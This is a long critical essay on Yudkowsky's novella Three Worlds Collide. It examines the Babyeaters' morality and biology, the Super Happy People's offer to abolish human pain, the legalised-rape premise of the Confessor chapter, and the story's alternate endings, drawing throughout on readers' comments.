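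This is coherent, but the story does not prove that the two moralities would still differ under better reasoning. The crew judge the Babyeaters to be slightly less intelligent than humans on average and more prone to rationalization, so someone who expects all ideal reasoners to agree on morality can say that the Babyeaters are not yet ideal. One reply is that a more careful Babyeater would notice the gap in their argument about evolution and drop the argument, but would still want to eat children, because the argument was never the reason.

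Peter Watts, a science fiction writer and Hugo Award nominee, recommended this part of the story on his blog in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, while the instalments were still coming out. He compared it to a first-contact story that Jonathan Swift might have written in the 1950s if he had known game theory. He called the Babyeaters' civilization "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral". He also enjoyed how the crew struggle to explain why eating babies is wrong, though they all feel certain that it is.

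DB Ellis, a commenter under the review, thought the Babyeaters were "simply wrong". Ellis held that the better moral view is the one an unbiased observer would reach if they understood everyone's experience from the inside. Such an observer would feel what the dying children feel, and those children make up 99% of the species. Someone replied that Ellis was treating human expectations about suffering as universal. Ellis denied this, saying the standard concerned what the children actually experience, and proposed making the adults experience it directly.

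Ellis was right that the children's point of view counts, but experiencing it might not change a Babyeater's mind. The adults already love the children and believe it is virtuous to overcome that love, so a parent who felt the child's agony more keenly might think the sacrifice nobler. Ellis acknowledged that even experiencing the children's point of view might not be enough. An ideal observer would have to care about the suffering as well as understand it, and the Babyeaters have learned throughout their history to overrule such care.

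### The argument over rescuing the children

The crew's quarrel begins when Akon says he wants peace and the Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, asks what will happen to the children. The Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on stories, starts to say that one can't impose human standards on aliens, and she slaps him. He suggests that the children might want to be eaten, but they run from their parents and have not yet developed the adult emotions that would make them approve of it. The Lady Sensory asks whether it would be right to let the Babyeaters eat human children merely because they wanted to, and nobody can find a relevant difference between the two cases.

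The simplest appeal to tolerance fails because respecting the Babyeaters' wishes means choosing the adults' wishes over those of the children they eat. The Lord Pilot wants to destroy the alien ship, keep the advantage of surprise and return with an army. Many adults would die, but he says that the adults kill ten times their own number of children every year.

The Master of Fandom asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up. They would develop the adult emotions and want to eat their own young. Humanity could exterminate the species or rule it forever. The Pilot suggests altering its genes so that each parent has only one child at a time. The psychologist says that such Babyeaters would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies and that it would be kinder to kill them.

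Akon refuses to fire because the Babyeaters have not fired. He sees the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. In the usual telling, the prisoners care only about their own sentences, and a decent person may feel some pull toward cooperation. Akon thinks he has met the dilemma in its true form, because cooperating means leaving millions of children to die, so betrayal seems morally right even if the other side cooperates.

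His reasoning has gaps. A commenter objected that the ships have three options (attack, raise shields or do nothing) and that raising shields protects one side without harming the other. The Pilot had also noticed that the Babyeaters gave up nothing by leaving their shields down, because the humans could break any shield they had. The Babyeaters' failure to attack is better evidence of good faith, because they could have fired first and fled in the hope of keeping a stronger and probably hostile species from following them home.

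The Pilot threatens to resign from human society and raise his own army. He quotes Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned against the slave trade in the 1780s. The comparison partly fits, because abolitionists also refused to treat a cruel practice as somebody else's custom, but freed slaves did not grow up needing to enslave their children. The Confessor stops the Pilot for a related reason. The Pilot has demanded that somebody do something without saying what should replace the present horror, and the Confessor calls this a violation of sanity. The Confessor takes no side on the moral question and tells the crew to keep discussing it before they propose solutions.

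One reader of Watts's review doubted that the crew knew enough to intervene. The reader argued that the crew's translations were often gibberish and that only an overconfident fool would rearrange a civilization on such evidence. Ellis replied that the humans had an entire archive and a long moral treatise. They also had recordings of children running away, which need little translation. The crew's harder problem is that none of them can describe a rescue that leaves the Babyeaters with lives they could bear. The arrival of a third ship interrupts the discussion.

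### The biology behind the Babyeaters

Watts thought the aliens were "radically cool" as biology. Several readers found them implausible, and Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. He had needed baby-eating aliens for his story, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and then added the explanation. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he had criticised some biologists for doing much the same thing. They liked the idea that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, and looked for a way evolution could have produced this restraint.

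The difficulty with their idea is that a predator that breeds less leaves food for its neighbours' young as well as its own. Yudkowsky gives the condition under which restraint can spread as

*C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>,

where *C* is what restraint costs the individual, *B* is what it gives to neighbours, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely neighbours are related on average. If restraint costs one offspring and gives the neighbours four, average relatedness has to exceed a quarter. In a simulation he cites, restraint survived alongside selfishness when it cost 3% of an individual's fitness and groups had 25 members. Doubling either the cost or the group size let selfishness take over completely. Punishment changes the calculation. If a tribe kills parents who break the rule, obeying it may cost a parent less than cheating does.

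In the experiment behind the Babyeaters, published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade kept laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and imposed selection on whole groups every 37 days. He bred from the groups with the most adults in one treatment and from the groups with the fewest in another, and he imposed no group selection on the controls. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), which Wade co-authored, describes a large response within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) gives the averages after nine rounds of selection as 178 beetles in the large-group line and 20 in the small-group line.

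Yudkowsky's essay describes only the selection for small groups. The adult beetles in that case evolved to eat more eggs and larvae, rather than to lay fewer eggs as someone hoping for harmony in nature might have expected. He concluded that natural selection can meet a target by means no human would have chosen, and the Babyeaters dramatize this well.

The experiment gives less support to the Babyeaters' history. Wade selected groups with few adults, and eating the young directly reduces the number of adults. The Babyeaters' tribes succeeded by raising more survivors, which is closer to Wade's selection for large groups, and Goldsby and colleagues note that cannibalism fell in that treatment. The story therefore depends on its extra premise that food was so short that a tribe could raise more young by killing most of them. The beetles' cannibalism also involved no sense of sacrifice and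 no punishment for sparing the young.

Researchers still dispute how much group selection matters in nature. The 2026 review found 280 studies that had measured selection at more than one level, but concluded that its strength and direction vary too much for any general rule. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argued that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it.

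Carl asked why the Babyeaters had not given each family its own pen. Yudkowsky replied that evolution often misses improvements that seem obvious to people. Carl then argued that the common pen would not last. In his example, adults spend 90% of their effort on producing young and 10% on feeding them, and a tribe has 5,000 young of whom 30 survive. A gene that led its carriers to punish stingy feeders would shift effort from producing doomed children to feeding the young. More young would survive, the tribe would win its wars, and there would be far fewer children to eat.

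Yudkowsky answered that infants might take so few resources to produce that having fewer would save little, and that the others would cast out anybody who enforced a new norm. Carl pointed out that the norm of eating babies had once been new too. He granted that the Babyeaters contradict no law of biology and called them "a probabilistic surprise", which seems fair.

TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide*, a wiki page of readers' puzzles about the novella, raises a different problem, which is that animals that have hundreds of young usually invest little in each one. A parent not attached to a particular child would give up nothing by eating it, just as a person makes no noble sacrifice by throwing out one mouldy strawberry from a bushel. Someone replied that intelligent beings can recognise a sacrifice without feeling attached, but the Babyeaters' morality depends on overcoming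 love.

One possible answer is that a parent who hid a child would have an extra descendant, so selection among individuals could preserve a fondness for one's own young even while the tribe punished it. But this defence of the sacrifice makes the common pen harder to explain, because it requires parents to recognise their own children in the crowd. Carl had already argued that if they can do that, feeding them separately should have been easy to evolve.

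One commenter also wondered why the young did not eat each other to improve their own chances, and a contributor to TV Tropes argued that the pens should have bred a species that sabotages its rivals. An experiment with Indian meal moths, reported by SciTechDaily, also suggests that the young might eat each other. The moths evolved less cannibalism when they interacted more often with siblings, but a communal pen mixes the young of many parents.

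How much these objections matter depends on the Babyeaters' purpose. They only have to be possible to show that an intelligent, cooperative species could have an abhorrent morality. But Carl thought that improbable creatures make poor warnings about how easily evolution could have missed human values, and he would have preferred a near miss based on something common in Earth's animals. He still believed that a large share of evolved civilizations would be at least as abhorrent. Yudkowsky asked him for a more likely and worse example, and added that he did not want orcs, because a conflict between "Good and Good" would make readers choose a side.

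### One difference or many?

The three minds in "Value is Fragile" each lack one thing that humans care about. One commenter thought the Babyeaters also differ from humans in a single respect, the age at which society declares an individual morally valuable. After the yearly slaughter, which they call the winnowing, they would presumably grieve over a death as humans do. Another reader had hoped for something stranger and found the sacrifice of individuals for the group too familiar.

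The suggestion about age does not fit the story. If the children had no moral value before the winnowing, eating them would be no sacrifice, and the Babyeaters would have nothing to be proud of. They value the children and believe that being good means killing them anyway. The difference also extends well beyond parenthood. They do not forgive and regard mercy as a kind of treason. In their theory of literature, every story is fundamentally about personal sacrifice and loss.

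In Yudkowsky's invented history, the Babyeaters diverged from the human path at a single point, when they solved a food shortage by killing their young. Much of the rest of their morality then evolved from the emotions that enforced this solution. Their values still overlap a great deal with human values. The adults have honour, curiosity and art, and the children play and explore. A human could recognise almost all of the Babyeaters' virtues and still be appalled by how they fit together.

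Despite the overlap, Yudkowsky preferred a universe of paperclips to one of Babyeaters, provided that the machine making the paperclips ran no simulations of sentient beings. Carl said he would rather have the Babyeaters. Yudkowsky considers a lifeless universe worth nothing, so he evidently thought the Babyeaters' world was worse than nothing, because the children's suffering outweighed the art and friendship.

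The links between Babyeater values also mean that correcting only one could be disastrous. The psychologist expects that the Babyeaters would hunt down and exterminate themselves if humans persuaded them that eating children is a terrible wrong, because they would still believe that wrongdoers deserve death and that sparing them is wicked.

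## The Super Happy People and their offer to end suffering

To the crew of the *Impossible Possible World*, the third ship looks repulsive, a blob with tentacles that have pimples that have hairs. It flies without shields because its hull can withstand the nova's radiation. It belongs to the Super Happy People, who are horrified by human life much as the humans are horrified by Babyeater life. *[SEQ RERUN] The Super Happy People (3/8)*, a post for LessWrong users rereading the novella, describes them as aliens who consider human pain "morally unacceptable".

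The Super Happy People's first message arrives in English, although the humans have sent them nothing. The crew had given a human archive to the Babyeaters, who passed it on to the Super Happy People, who ran a translation program on it. The message says that they love humanity, want it to be super happy and would like to have sex. After some thought, the psychologist decides that this is a reasonable greeting for strangers, because reproduction is the best single guess at what any evolved intelligence would enjoy.

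### A species that talks by having sex

Humans store hereditary information in DNA and think with neurons. The Super Happy People apparently use one system for both, so they exchange thoughts when they have sex. The psychologist suspects that this was their only means of communication even before they became intelligent. Whole patterns of emotion, including their counterpart of love, have grown up around it. The translator renders what they do at such moments as "untranslatable 2". When their first spokesman learns that humans have two separate systems, he weeps, because he had hoped to find love among the stars. Akon, the human commander, protests that caring for someone and wanting to protect them is very important to humans, but the alien considers this an imitation.

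The same biology explains strange details in the pornographic recording that came with the greeting. The human couple in it recite multiplication tables, presumably because sex that conveys no information makes little sense to the aliens. The recording also presents childbirth as a pleasure to be drawn out, which it is for the aliens. One reader doubted that such creatures could evolve, because hereditary information needs a dense carrier such as DNA, but large molecules drift too slowly to carry thoughts fast enough for an animal to react.

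Their sympathy is so strong that it can disable them. When they learn what happens to Babyeater children, almost the whole crew breaks down and retires to the ship's Pleasuring Center. Three members called kiritsugu take command. They follow a tradition begun by individuals who gave up happiness to become better at helping others. The rest of the species forcibly returned those individuals to normal. The Lady 3rd, the kiritsugu who negotiates with Akon, mentions this history without apparent regret. Long before they met humans, her people had overridden their own members' considered choice to live with less happiness.

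They are also far more powerful than humanity, and the human crew has no hope of winning a war against them. The ship's programmer estimates from the timing of their replies that they think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans. Their technology suggests they are about 1,200 years past their scientific revolution, measured in human-equivalent thinking time, and 200 years ahead of humanity. At their speed, 1,200 years of thinking would take 40 to 80 calendar years. The psychologist suspects they took about 30, because they can pass on skills through sex and every individual may know what their greatest scientists knew. Their ship absorbs matter and energy from the nova and grows by 2% an hour, fast enough to double and divide every 35 hours.

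### Why they object to human pain

The Lady 3rd begins with the human preferences for pleasure over pain, truth over lies and peace over violence. Her species acted on the same preferences and, once it had the technology, abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. It has no crime or war, and its members never communicate anything they disbelieve, which rules out humour, modesty and fiction. She cannot tell whether humans have not "repaired" themselves by mistake or because they want something different. Either way, her people feel human suffering as their own, and she asks humanity to end it.

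Akon answers that her people must also think pain is sometimes better than pleasure, since they would surely think less of themselves if they did not hurt when others hurt. She replies with a point about probability. Let *V* be Akon's hypothesis that her species values its sympathetic pain. Let *S* be the simpler hypothesis that it has a general ability to feel what others feel and never bothered to make an exception for pain. The evidence *E* is that her people do hurt when others hurt. By Bayes's theorem,

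*P*(*V* | *E*) / *P*(*S* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *V*) / *P*(*E* | *S*)] × [*P*(*V*) / *P*(*S*)].

Both hypotheses predict the evidence, so the ratio in the first pair of brackets is close to 1 and the evidence barely favours either. Akon has noticed that his hypothesis would explain her people's pain and has mistaken this for a good reason to believe it. She tells him that *S* is true. Her people had not expected to meet a species that could travel between stars and still suffered. If they ever find such a species and circumstances make repair impossible, they will replace their sympathetic pain with a painless urge to help.

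One commenter thought Akon had missed a better reply. The Lady 3rd had just admitted that her people tolerate a pain they do not value, because removing it would complicate a faculty they do value. Humans could likewise say that few of them want pain for its own sake, but that they do not know how to remove it without damaging other things they care about. Her bafflement at their reluctance is evidence that her people do not understand humans well enough to alter them safely. She partly concedes this when she says that her people are "still trying to untangle" how humans can prefer pleasure and yet defend pain.

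Her next argument is about children, so it does not require her to understand human adults. Akon says that humans chose to live this way. She answers that choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children have not chosen it. She says that a child in pain does not think about what the pain means but only calls for it to stop, and that her people will answer that call even if it takes 65,536 ships. Akon has no reply, and later he asks himself why humans only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

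A commenter extended her reasoning by proposing that the Super Happy People should invite human infants to leave their parents. The commenter thought every infant would accept and would be right to. Someone else replied that children are rarely keen to leave home. Children want particular people as well as relief from pain, so asking for the pain to stop does not mean they would agree to everything the Super Happy People might do to stop it.

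### What each species would have to change

In the fifth chapter, Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her people intend to do. She says she should have heard a human proposal first, so that hers would not influence it, but she tells him their current plan. Her people want to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" until each finds the result acceptable, and to compensate everyone for the changes that others demand of them.

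| Species | What it would give up | What it would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | A new life cycle, in which children become self-aware only after the yearly hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they become sentient; untranslatable 2 |
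| Super Happy People | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures | Having and eating extra infants as humans would; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour |

The Babyeaters' victims could still flee, scream and even voice simple objections, but they would not be conscious and so could not suffer. Humans and Super Happy People both want this change, so in exchange both must adopt part of the Babyeaters' morality. The Super Happy People also want humans to stop suffering. In return, they will learn to seek pleasure in more complex ways and take up art and humour, though they will still refuse to lie. They describe untranslatable 2 as a gift that would enhance human love on its own terms. It would also let the two species have sex by mechanical means, which the Super Happy People greatly desire.

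Each species that asks another to change therefore changes itself in return. If the Babyeaters care how other species live, a galaxy in which humans also eat infants is better by their standards. The same is true for humans if they would like the Super Happy People to have jokes and better art. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the aliens were willing to do this because they were simply being nice. He had made them as nice as a species could be while remaining "utterly alien and irrevocably opposed to human values", and observed that some readers had begun to agree with them.

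### Is the compromise fair?

Akon thinks the Super Happy People's proposal may be the best general procedure for species whose values conflict. He points out to his officers that it offers humans more than the humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, whom nobody had thought of compensating. He also has the impression that the Super Happy People would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side.

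Readers were less impressed. One called the deal "preposterously one-sided", since alien art and jokes are worth very little to a species that must give up its identity to get them. Another did not see why humans should make large concessions to change how the Super Happy People live among themselves. A third thought the aliens had misunderstood Akon. He explained that he had held back from attacking the Babyeaters because they had not attacked him, and the Lady 3rd concluded that humans are "symmetrists". But he had been reasoning about a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a person can return good behaviour without wanting every concession matched by a similar one.

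The Babyeaters' response is a bigger problem for the claim that the offer is fair. The Lady 3rd predicts that they will refuse and says that her people will then impose the changes by force. A commenter asked how an offer could be fair if only the side that wrote it accepts it, and suggested that the Super Happy People should have offered more until the Babyeaters agreed.

Much depends on what the deal is compared with. Write *U*(*deal*) for its value to a species by that species' own standards, *U*(*alone*) for the value of being left alone, and *U*(*forced*) for the value of being changed without any compensation. A voluntary trade requires

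*U*(*deal*) ≥ *U*(*alone*)

for everyone involved. The Babyeaters' refusal suggests that the deal fails this test for them. It could still pass the weaker test

*U*(*deal*) ≥ *U*(*forced*),

because a conqueror who compensates you is better than one who doesn't. The Super Happy People are generous by the second standard, and Akon praises them for it, but the first is the usual standard for an agreement between free parties. They could reply that the Babyeaters have no right to be left alone while they torture their children. That is a reasonable defence, but it justifies intervention on the children's behalf and does not show that the adults have struck a fair bargain.

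The terms also protect the Super Happy People better than the other two species. They will complicate their pleasures only if the total amount of pleasure does not fall significantly, and neither of the other species gets a similar guarantee for what it values most. The Babyeaters would still eat their young, but the bodies they ate would have no minds, so the ritual would lose most of its sacrifice.

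Two commenters worried about what would happen if the Super Happy People kept meeting aliens and compromising with them all. If each meeting moved a species halfway toward a new neighbour's values, after ten meetings its original values would make up about a thousandth of the mixture. A species that follows this policy may end up with a civilization that nobody at the start would have wanted.

### The humans' own plan for the Babyeaters

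The crew cannot easily complain about such treatment, because they have been planning something similar. Before the Lady 3rd makes her proposal, Akon's officers show him the crew's best ideas. Humanity would ask the Super Happy People to alter Babyeater children so they do not grow up wanting to eat their own. It would sterilise the adults and imprison any who resisted. If prison cost too much, humanity would kill most of them and keep enough alive to preserve their culture for the children. Humans would supply the money and labour for the invasion, and the Super Happy People the technology.

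Akon sees at once that the plan leaves out what the Super Happy People are supposed to do with humanity. The crew had raised the same problem in their comments. Akon told the Lady 3rd that humans would override the Babyeater adults because the children are unwilling victims, and she applies the same reasoning to human parents. Both the Babyeater adults and the human parents can say that they endorse their way of life and that outsiders don't appreciate their reasons.

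A person could consistently hold that outsiders should intervene to stop mass killing by torture but should tolerate the ordinary pains of growing up. Nearly all Babyeater children die slowly and in agony, while human children in this future have broken fingers and embarrassing moments, and nearly all of them grow up able to decide for themselves whether such things were worth it. Human parents also do not hurt their children as the central act of their morality.

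This principle would justify rescuing the Babyeater children without giving the Super Happy People permission to alter humans. But it assumes a human view of how much pain is tolerable, and the Super Happy People tolerate none. The crew's answer would satisfy other humans, but they would have no way to make the Lady 3rd accept it.

Michael Vassar noted another asymmetry. Human values don't attract the Babyeaters, but the Super Happy People's values look to many humans like a purer version of their own. Another commenter thought the two cases were more alike, because the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but think eating the young matters more, just as humans dislike suffering but think self-determination matters more. Both comments seem right, since humans share the Lady 3rd's concern about suffering but disagree with her about what may outweigh it.

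### The case for accepting

A fair number of readers would have accepted the offer. One said they had never needed stitches or had their heart broken, and didn't feel they were missing anything. The same reader thought humanity needed powerful allies much more than it needed its aches and pains. Another asked what was so objectionable about the offer, since people would keep their art and science, gain new emotions and better sex, and never feel disgust at eating creatures without minds. A third worried that the next alien species might be less friendly, and wanted the Super Happy People's technology for defence.

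The usual objection to a life of pure pleasure does not fit the Super Happy People well. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on a wiki about storytelling, begins with wireheading, which many people would refuse because they want to keep their friends, create things and learn about the world. But the Super Happy People have friends, make things and explore. They came to the nova because they detected the same disturbance as everyone else, and they were delighted to find strangers there. John Stuart Mill contrasted a dissatisfied Socrates with a satisfied pig, but the essay suggests that the choice here is between a dissatisfied Socrates and a satisfied Archimedes.

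All The Tropes is right that these aliens are much more than pleasure machines. Their lives lack some things that most humans would miss, including fiction and jokes, but they are willing to acquire a sense of humour. The essay shows that a species can be happy all the time and still be curious and sociable. This does not mean that humans would stay so, or remain much like themselves, if somebody removed their capacity to suffer.

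### What else would go with the pain

The three things humans would have to give up are connected to things they would want to keep. Embarrassment hurts because people care what others think of them. Romantic trouble arises because people want particular partners who are free to refuse them. To abolish it, the Super Happy People would have to make everyone's desires match or make refusal painless. It is hard to see how someone could long for one person and feel no worse when that person says no. Grief raises the same difficulty, though the Lady 3rd does not list it.

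In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky had favoured psychological nudges that would have removed much romantic misery but left some trouble. The Super Happy People want to remove all trouble, and they would not let humans design the changes.

A commenter described how the alteration might go wrong. The Super Happy People would begin by removing suffering, and the change in brain chemistry would drive everyone happily insane. They would then have to stabilise the altered brains without a model to work toward, because no sane human brain without suffering has ever existed. People without shame or guilt might also behave much worse, so the aliens would have to remove aggression. Every correction would require others, and whenever the aliens were unsure what to do, they would probably fall back on their own psychology. They would end up with a creature that thinks like one of the Super Happy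 People and has a few token human values. The commenter thought more of humanity would survive if humans controlled the process.

This is the best objection to the offer because it doesn't depend on believing that pain is good. But it is a forecast, and the evidence in the novella is mixed. The Super Happy People abolished their own pain without going mad or losing interest in the world, so a capable mind does not have to suffer. But they have a different kind of brain, and a species that shares its thoughts so intimately may never have needed guilt to keep it peaceful. They also misunderstood human childbirth in their first message, though their translation software improves very quickly, and by the fifth chapter the Lady 3rd can see at a glance that Akon is exhausted.

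Bodily pain may be easier to replace than grief or guilt. One reader mentioned people born without the ability to feel pain, who may not notice an injury until it is serious. A painless warning could perhaps serve the same purpose as pain, much as the Lady 3rd's people would replace sympathetic pain with an urge to help. Another reader would accept the offer if removing pain did not damage the rest of human development. That reader and the critic could agree completely about what is valuable and still disagree about whether to accept, because they expect different results from the change.

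Another suggestion was to turn off pain by default and let anyone who wanted it turn it back on. This would answer the argument about children, who would suffer only if they later chose to. The Super Happy People might still refuse, because they would feel the pain of every adult who made that choice. They could avoid this by changing their own sympathy, but the Lady 3rd would do that only for species whose circumstances prevent repair. If a species can be altered but does not want to be, she expects it to change anyway.

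### Akon's decision

The ship's pilot immediately rejects the proposal. He says that the Super Happy People want to make humans into something inhuman, but he gives no further argument, and the psychologist observes that refusal does not seem to be an option. The engineer then reveals that the crew can refuse, because he has discovered from the Babyeaters' scientific data that an ordinary starship engine can make a star explode. Destroying the star that the ship is orbiting would kill the crew, but it would also close the only known route from the Super Happy People to humanity.

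The officers are ready to set off the explosion until Akon reminds them that it would also cut off the Babyeaters. Nobody could then reach the children, and the eating would go on indefinitely. Keeping humanity unchanged would now mean accepting the children's suffering as well as ordinary human suffering. Even someone who considers the alteration a disaster has to ask whether preventing it is worth leaving the children to die.

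Akon expects the altered species to be "something less than human", though not by much. It would still have art, stories and love, and he jokes that he has gone entire hours without pain and did not mind it. He is guessing, and readers must too, since neither chapter shows anyone who has undergone the change. Readers who imagine their present lives without headaches will find his reluctance puzzling, but they will understand the pilot if they imagine a stranger with their memories.

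He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept. She then asks whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship, and when he says no, her ship destroys it. She explains that her people had promised the Babyeaters nothing and that more children would have died during any delay. Some readers took this as a reason to distrust the whole offer, because the Babyeaters had behaved peacefully toward everyone. Another reader replied that ordinary invaders would have destroyed the human ship as well. Another suspected that the Super Happy People had spared it only to learn where the rest of humanity lived.

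The Lady 3rd expects the transformation of the Babyeaters to take several weeks. Humanity will be next, and she hopes Akon does not mind waiting.

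## The future humans and the novella's two endings

The humans whom the Super Happy People want to alter have already changed a great deal since our time. Yudkowsky shows how much in the novella's fourth chapter, *Interlude with the Confessor*, set shortly before the Lady 3rd makes her offer. Akon is alone with the Ship's Confessor, who may stun any crew member who goes mad. Akon is exhausted and asks whether humanity took the wrong path.

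The Confessor replies that the aliens give him no new reason to think so, because neither species is asking the human question of what is right. He then asks whether Akon would prefer to have sex all day and live without pain or sorrow. Akon says not really. The Confessor says that Akon has judged, and asks what else there is.

One commenter called the Confessor's question a false dilemma. Another, Martin, would have chosen good health, no pain, and sex as a pleasant pastime rather than a full-time job. They were right to object, because the Super Happy People also explore and make friends. The Confessor is asking about a caricature of their lives, so Akon's answer does not settle how he should respond to the real offer.

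### The Confessor's five hundred years

Akon guesses that the Confessor is very old, and the Confessor draws back his hood. He was born on Earth five centuries earlier, before star travel and anti-ageing drugs, as were fewer than one in a million living humans. In those days he was a violent thief and drug dealer.

He remembers a world with so many problems that charity hardly seemed to help. Someone with one bee sting will pay a lot for a remedy, he says, but someone with five sees little point in treating just one. As war and hunger declined, altruists had fewer causes to divide their money among, and eventually they rescued him too.

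Despite this progress, the Confessor doubts that humanity would have saved the Babyeater children on its own. He thinks people would have felt outraged at first, then considered what they would have to give up, waited for somebody else to act, and grown used to the horror. Akon tells him that he is wrong about modern people. The story never settles who is right, because the Super Happy People take over the rescue. The Confessor also says that saving the children could outweigh even humanity's extermination, which helps explain why he later chooses a plan that leaves the Super Happy People free to reach the children.

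The ship's Confessor believes that people his age remember too many disasters to lead. Many of them have become Confessors, who advise but may not command, and only the young may govern.

### The legalisation of rape

To explain this rule, the Confessor asks whether Akon knows that non-consensual sex was once illegal. Akon has heard of "the Prohibition" and assumes everyone was glad when it ended. He thinks flirting must have been dull when a man could tease a woman too far and know that she couldn't legally force sex on him. The Confessor reveals that the oldest humans thought the future had gone wrong when their children legalised rape, and that they nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon tries not to smile and asks how much the Confessor lost by betting on catastrophe in the prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen and the prices serve as probability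 estimates. The Confessor gives up explaining.

Yudkowsky called this a Weirdtopia premise, a future that would shock people today but might still be an improvement. Until this point the crew seem like modern people with better technology. The passage briefly puts readers in the Confessor's position, facing descendants who cannot see what is wrong.

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he imagined a society where "the boundaries of consent have been redrawn in different places" rather than removed. In some matters, no would still mean no. An unwanted kiss might be a serious violation, but it would not carry the threat of injury or death. He compared it to having a naked photo posted on the internet. He acknowledged that none of this is in the story. In a note below the chapter, he states that continuing after someone says no is rape and that he supports the law on this.

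Readers tried to work out how such a society could function. One suggested that everyone might carry a tiny security robot and switch it off if they liked risk. James Andrix proposed a "freedom of intercourse", under which stopping someone from having sex with you would be as improper as stopping them from talking to you. Years later, someone replied that talking to an unwilling listener doesn't require force, because sound reaches the ear anyway. Another reader asked what would happen if twelve people wanted the same person at once.

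Another commenter complained that such explanations defeat the purpose, because a harmless custom is not shocking. Yudkowsky's premise has the same problem. It is hard to believe that the world of Akon's contemporaries is better in this respect if they permit what we call rape, but if they permit something much milder, the Confessor's horror looks like a misunderstanding about a word.

Other readers objected to the choice of example. One woman wished that Yudkowsky had considered how people use rape to torture and dominate women before tossing it into a badly explained line about a mature future society. Another commenter predicted that many women would find it hard to treat the idea as a hypothetical, and had never seen a man choose a premise that would be as hard for men to treat that way. A later reader observed that many changes that offended past generations had given people more rights.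 Legalising rape takes a protection away, so it is a poor example of the moral changes that have usually shocked older generations.

Yudkowsky said that the topic had taken over the comments, which was not as good as he had hoped, though the reaction was not as bad as he had feared. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor* reopened the chapter for discussion on LessWrong, where a reader called Edmund asked whether Yudkowsky's thinking about consent had changed, and whether the chapter would be better if it treated the subject at more length or left it out.

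The passage also fits awkwardly into the novella's argument. One commenter thought it was meant to be abhorrent, to warn that humans had already altered one of their values and should not let the Super Happy People alter more. But Akon's civilization is peaceful and generous, and the Confessor no longer trusts his own generation to judge it. If his horror was a poor guide to the changes his descendants made, their horror at the changes the aliens want may be unreliable too. Another commenter argued that people who had legalised overriding each other's consent had little ground to complain when a gentler species overrode theirs.

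One difference is that the humans changed their own law, whereas the Super Happy People will impose their changes from outside within weeks. A reader who was not sure the compromise would be very bad disliked its suddenness and external origin more than the final result. That objection is a good reason to want a slower process under human control, but it does not show that the altered humans would live badly.

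### The search for another ending

Yudkowsky posted the fifth chapter on 3 February 2009. It ends after Akon has accepted the offer and ordered the ship home, when the pilot screams and lunges forward and the Confessor raises his stunner. Yudkowsky then announced that he had written two endings. In the first, the Confessor stuns the pilot. Yudkowsky kept the second secret and said it would become the True Ending only if someone suggested it in the comments before he posted the first the next day.

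Yudkowsky would publish both endings in any case. Their names come from visual novels, a kind of interactive fiction that often has several endings, and "true" meant the one that happened in the story's world. So the label does not mean that the characters in the True Ending do the right thing.

Readers sent in dozens of ideas. Several wanted the Confessor to stun Akon, who had negotiated under pressure with a being that thought many times faster than he did. Some suspected that both alien species were a hoax. Yudkowsky answered that the nova had sent a disturbance along every starline connected to it, so it had worked as a rendezvous signal. (Starlines are the routes that make faster-than-light travel possible.)

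Others preferred blackmail. The crew could threaten to blow up the star they were orbiting, which would strand the Babyeater children, unless the Super Happy People rescued the children and left humanity alone. Or humans could threaten to hurt themselves, since the Super Happy People would feel their pain. One reader pointed out that a single ship, with no way to contact the rest of humanity, was badly placed to blackmail a superior power.

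The most promising plans used the engineer's discovery that an ordinary ship can destroy a star, which closes its starlines. They differed in which star to destroy and when.

| Star to destroy | Who would die | The Babyeater children |
|---|---|---|
| The star at the meeting place, at once | The crew | Nobody could reach them |
| The same star, after a Super Happy fleet has passed through | The crew | The fleet could still rescue them |
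| The first star on the Super Happy side | The crew and anyone living there | Humans might rescue them |
| Huygens, the human colony one jump back | The crew and everyone left in the system | The Super Happy People could still rescue them |

Destroying Huygens was the hidden answer. A reader who proposed it wrote that they might not do it, depending on how many people lived there, and that they were not entirely opposed to the aliens' offer. Yudkowsky himself first thought of blowing up Earth's sun. When a commenter asked why, he said that Huygens hadn't crossed his mind, and that he saw it was the better option as soon as it did.

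Far fewer people would die if the crew waited for the fleet. A critic thought this plan was too trusting, because the aliens had better technology and might not behave as expected. The plan's author replied that the crew could watch the fleet and set off the explosion if it headed for the wrong starline. The Normal Ending suggests that this would have been difficult, because a Super Happy ship follows the humans home almost immediately. But the crew in the True Ending never discuss the plan, and they should have before killing billions of people.

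### The Normal Ending

A few weeks later, Akon stands on a hotel balcony on Earth, under guard because many people want to attack him. The streets below are full of frightened people looking up at the sky, and many others have already killed themselves.

A quarter of the ship's crew committed suicide when they learned what they would lose under the agreement, and Akon thinks the proportion on Earth is probably higher. Many parents killed their children as well. The government tried to prevent this but had little power over people who were going to die anyway. It hides the deaths from the Super Happy People, who would have tried to stop them. Officials refuse to publish figures, and workers carry out the bodies in plain boxes in case an alien ship is watching.

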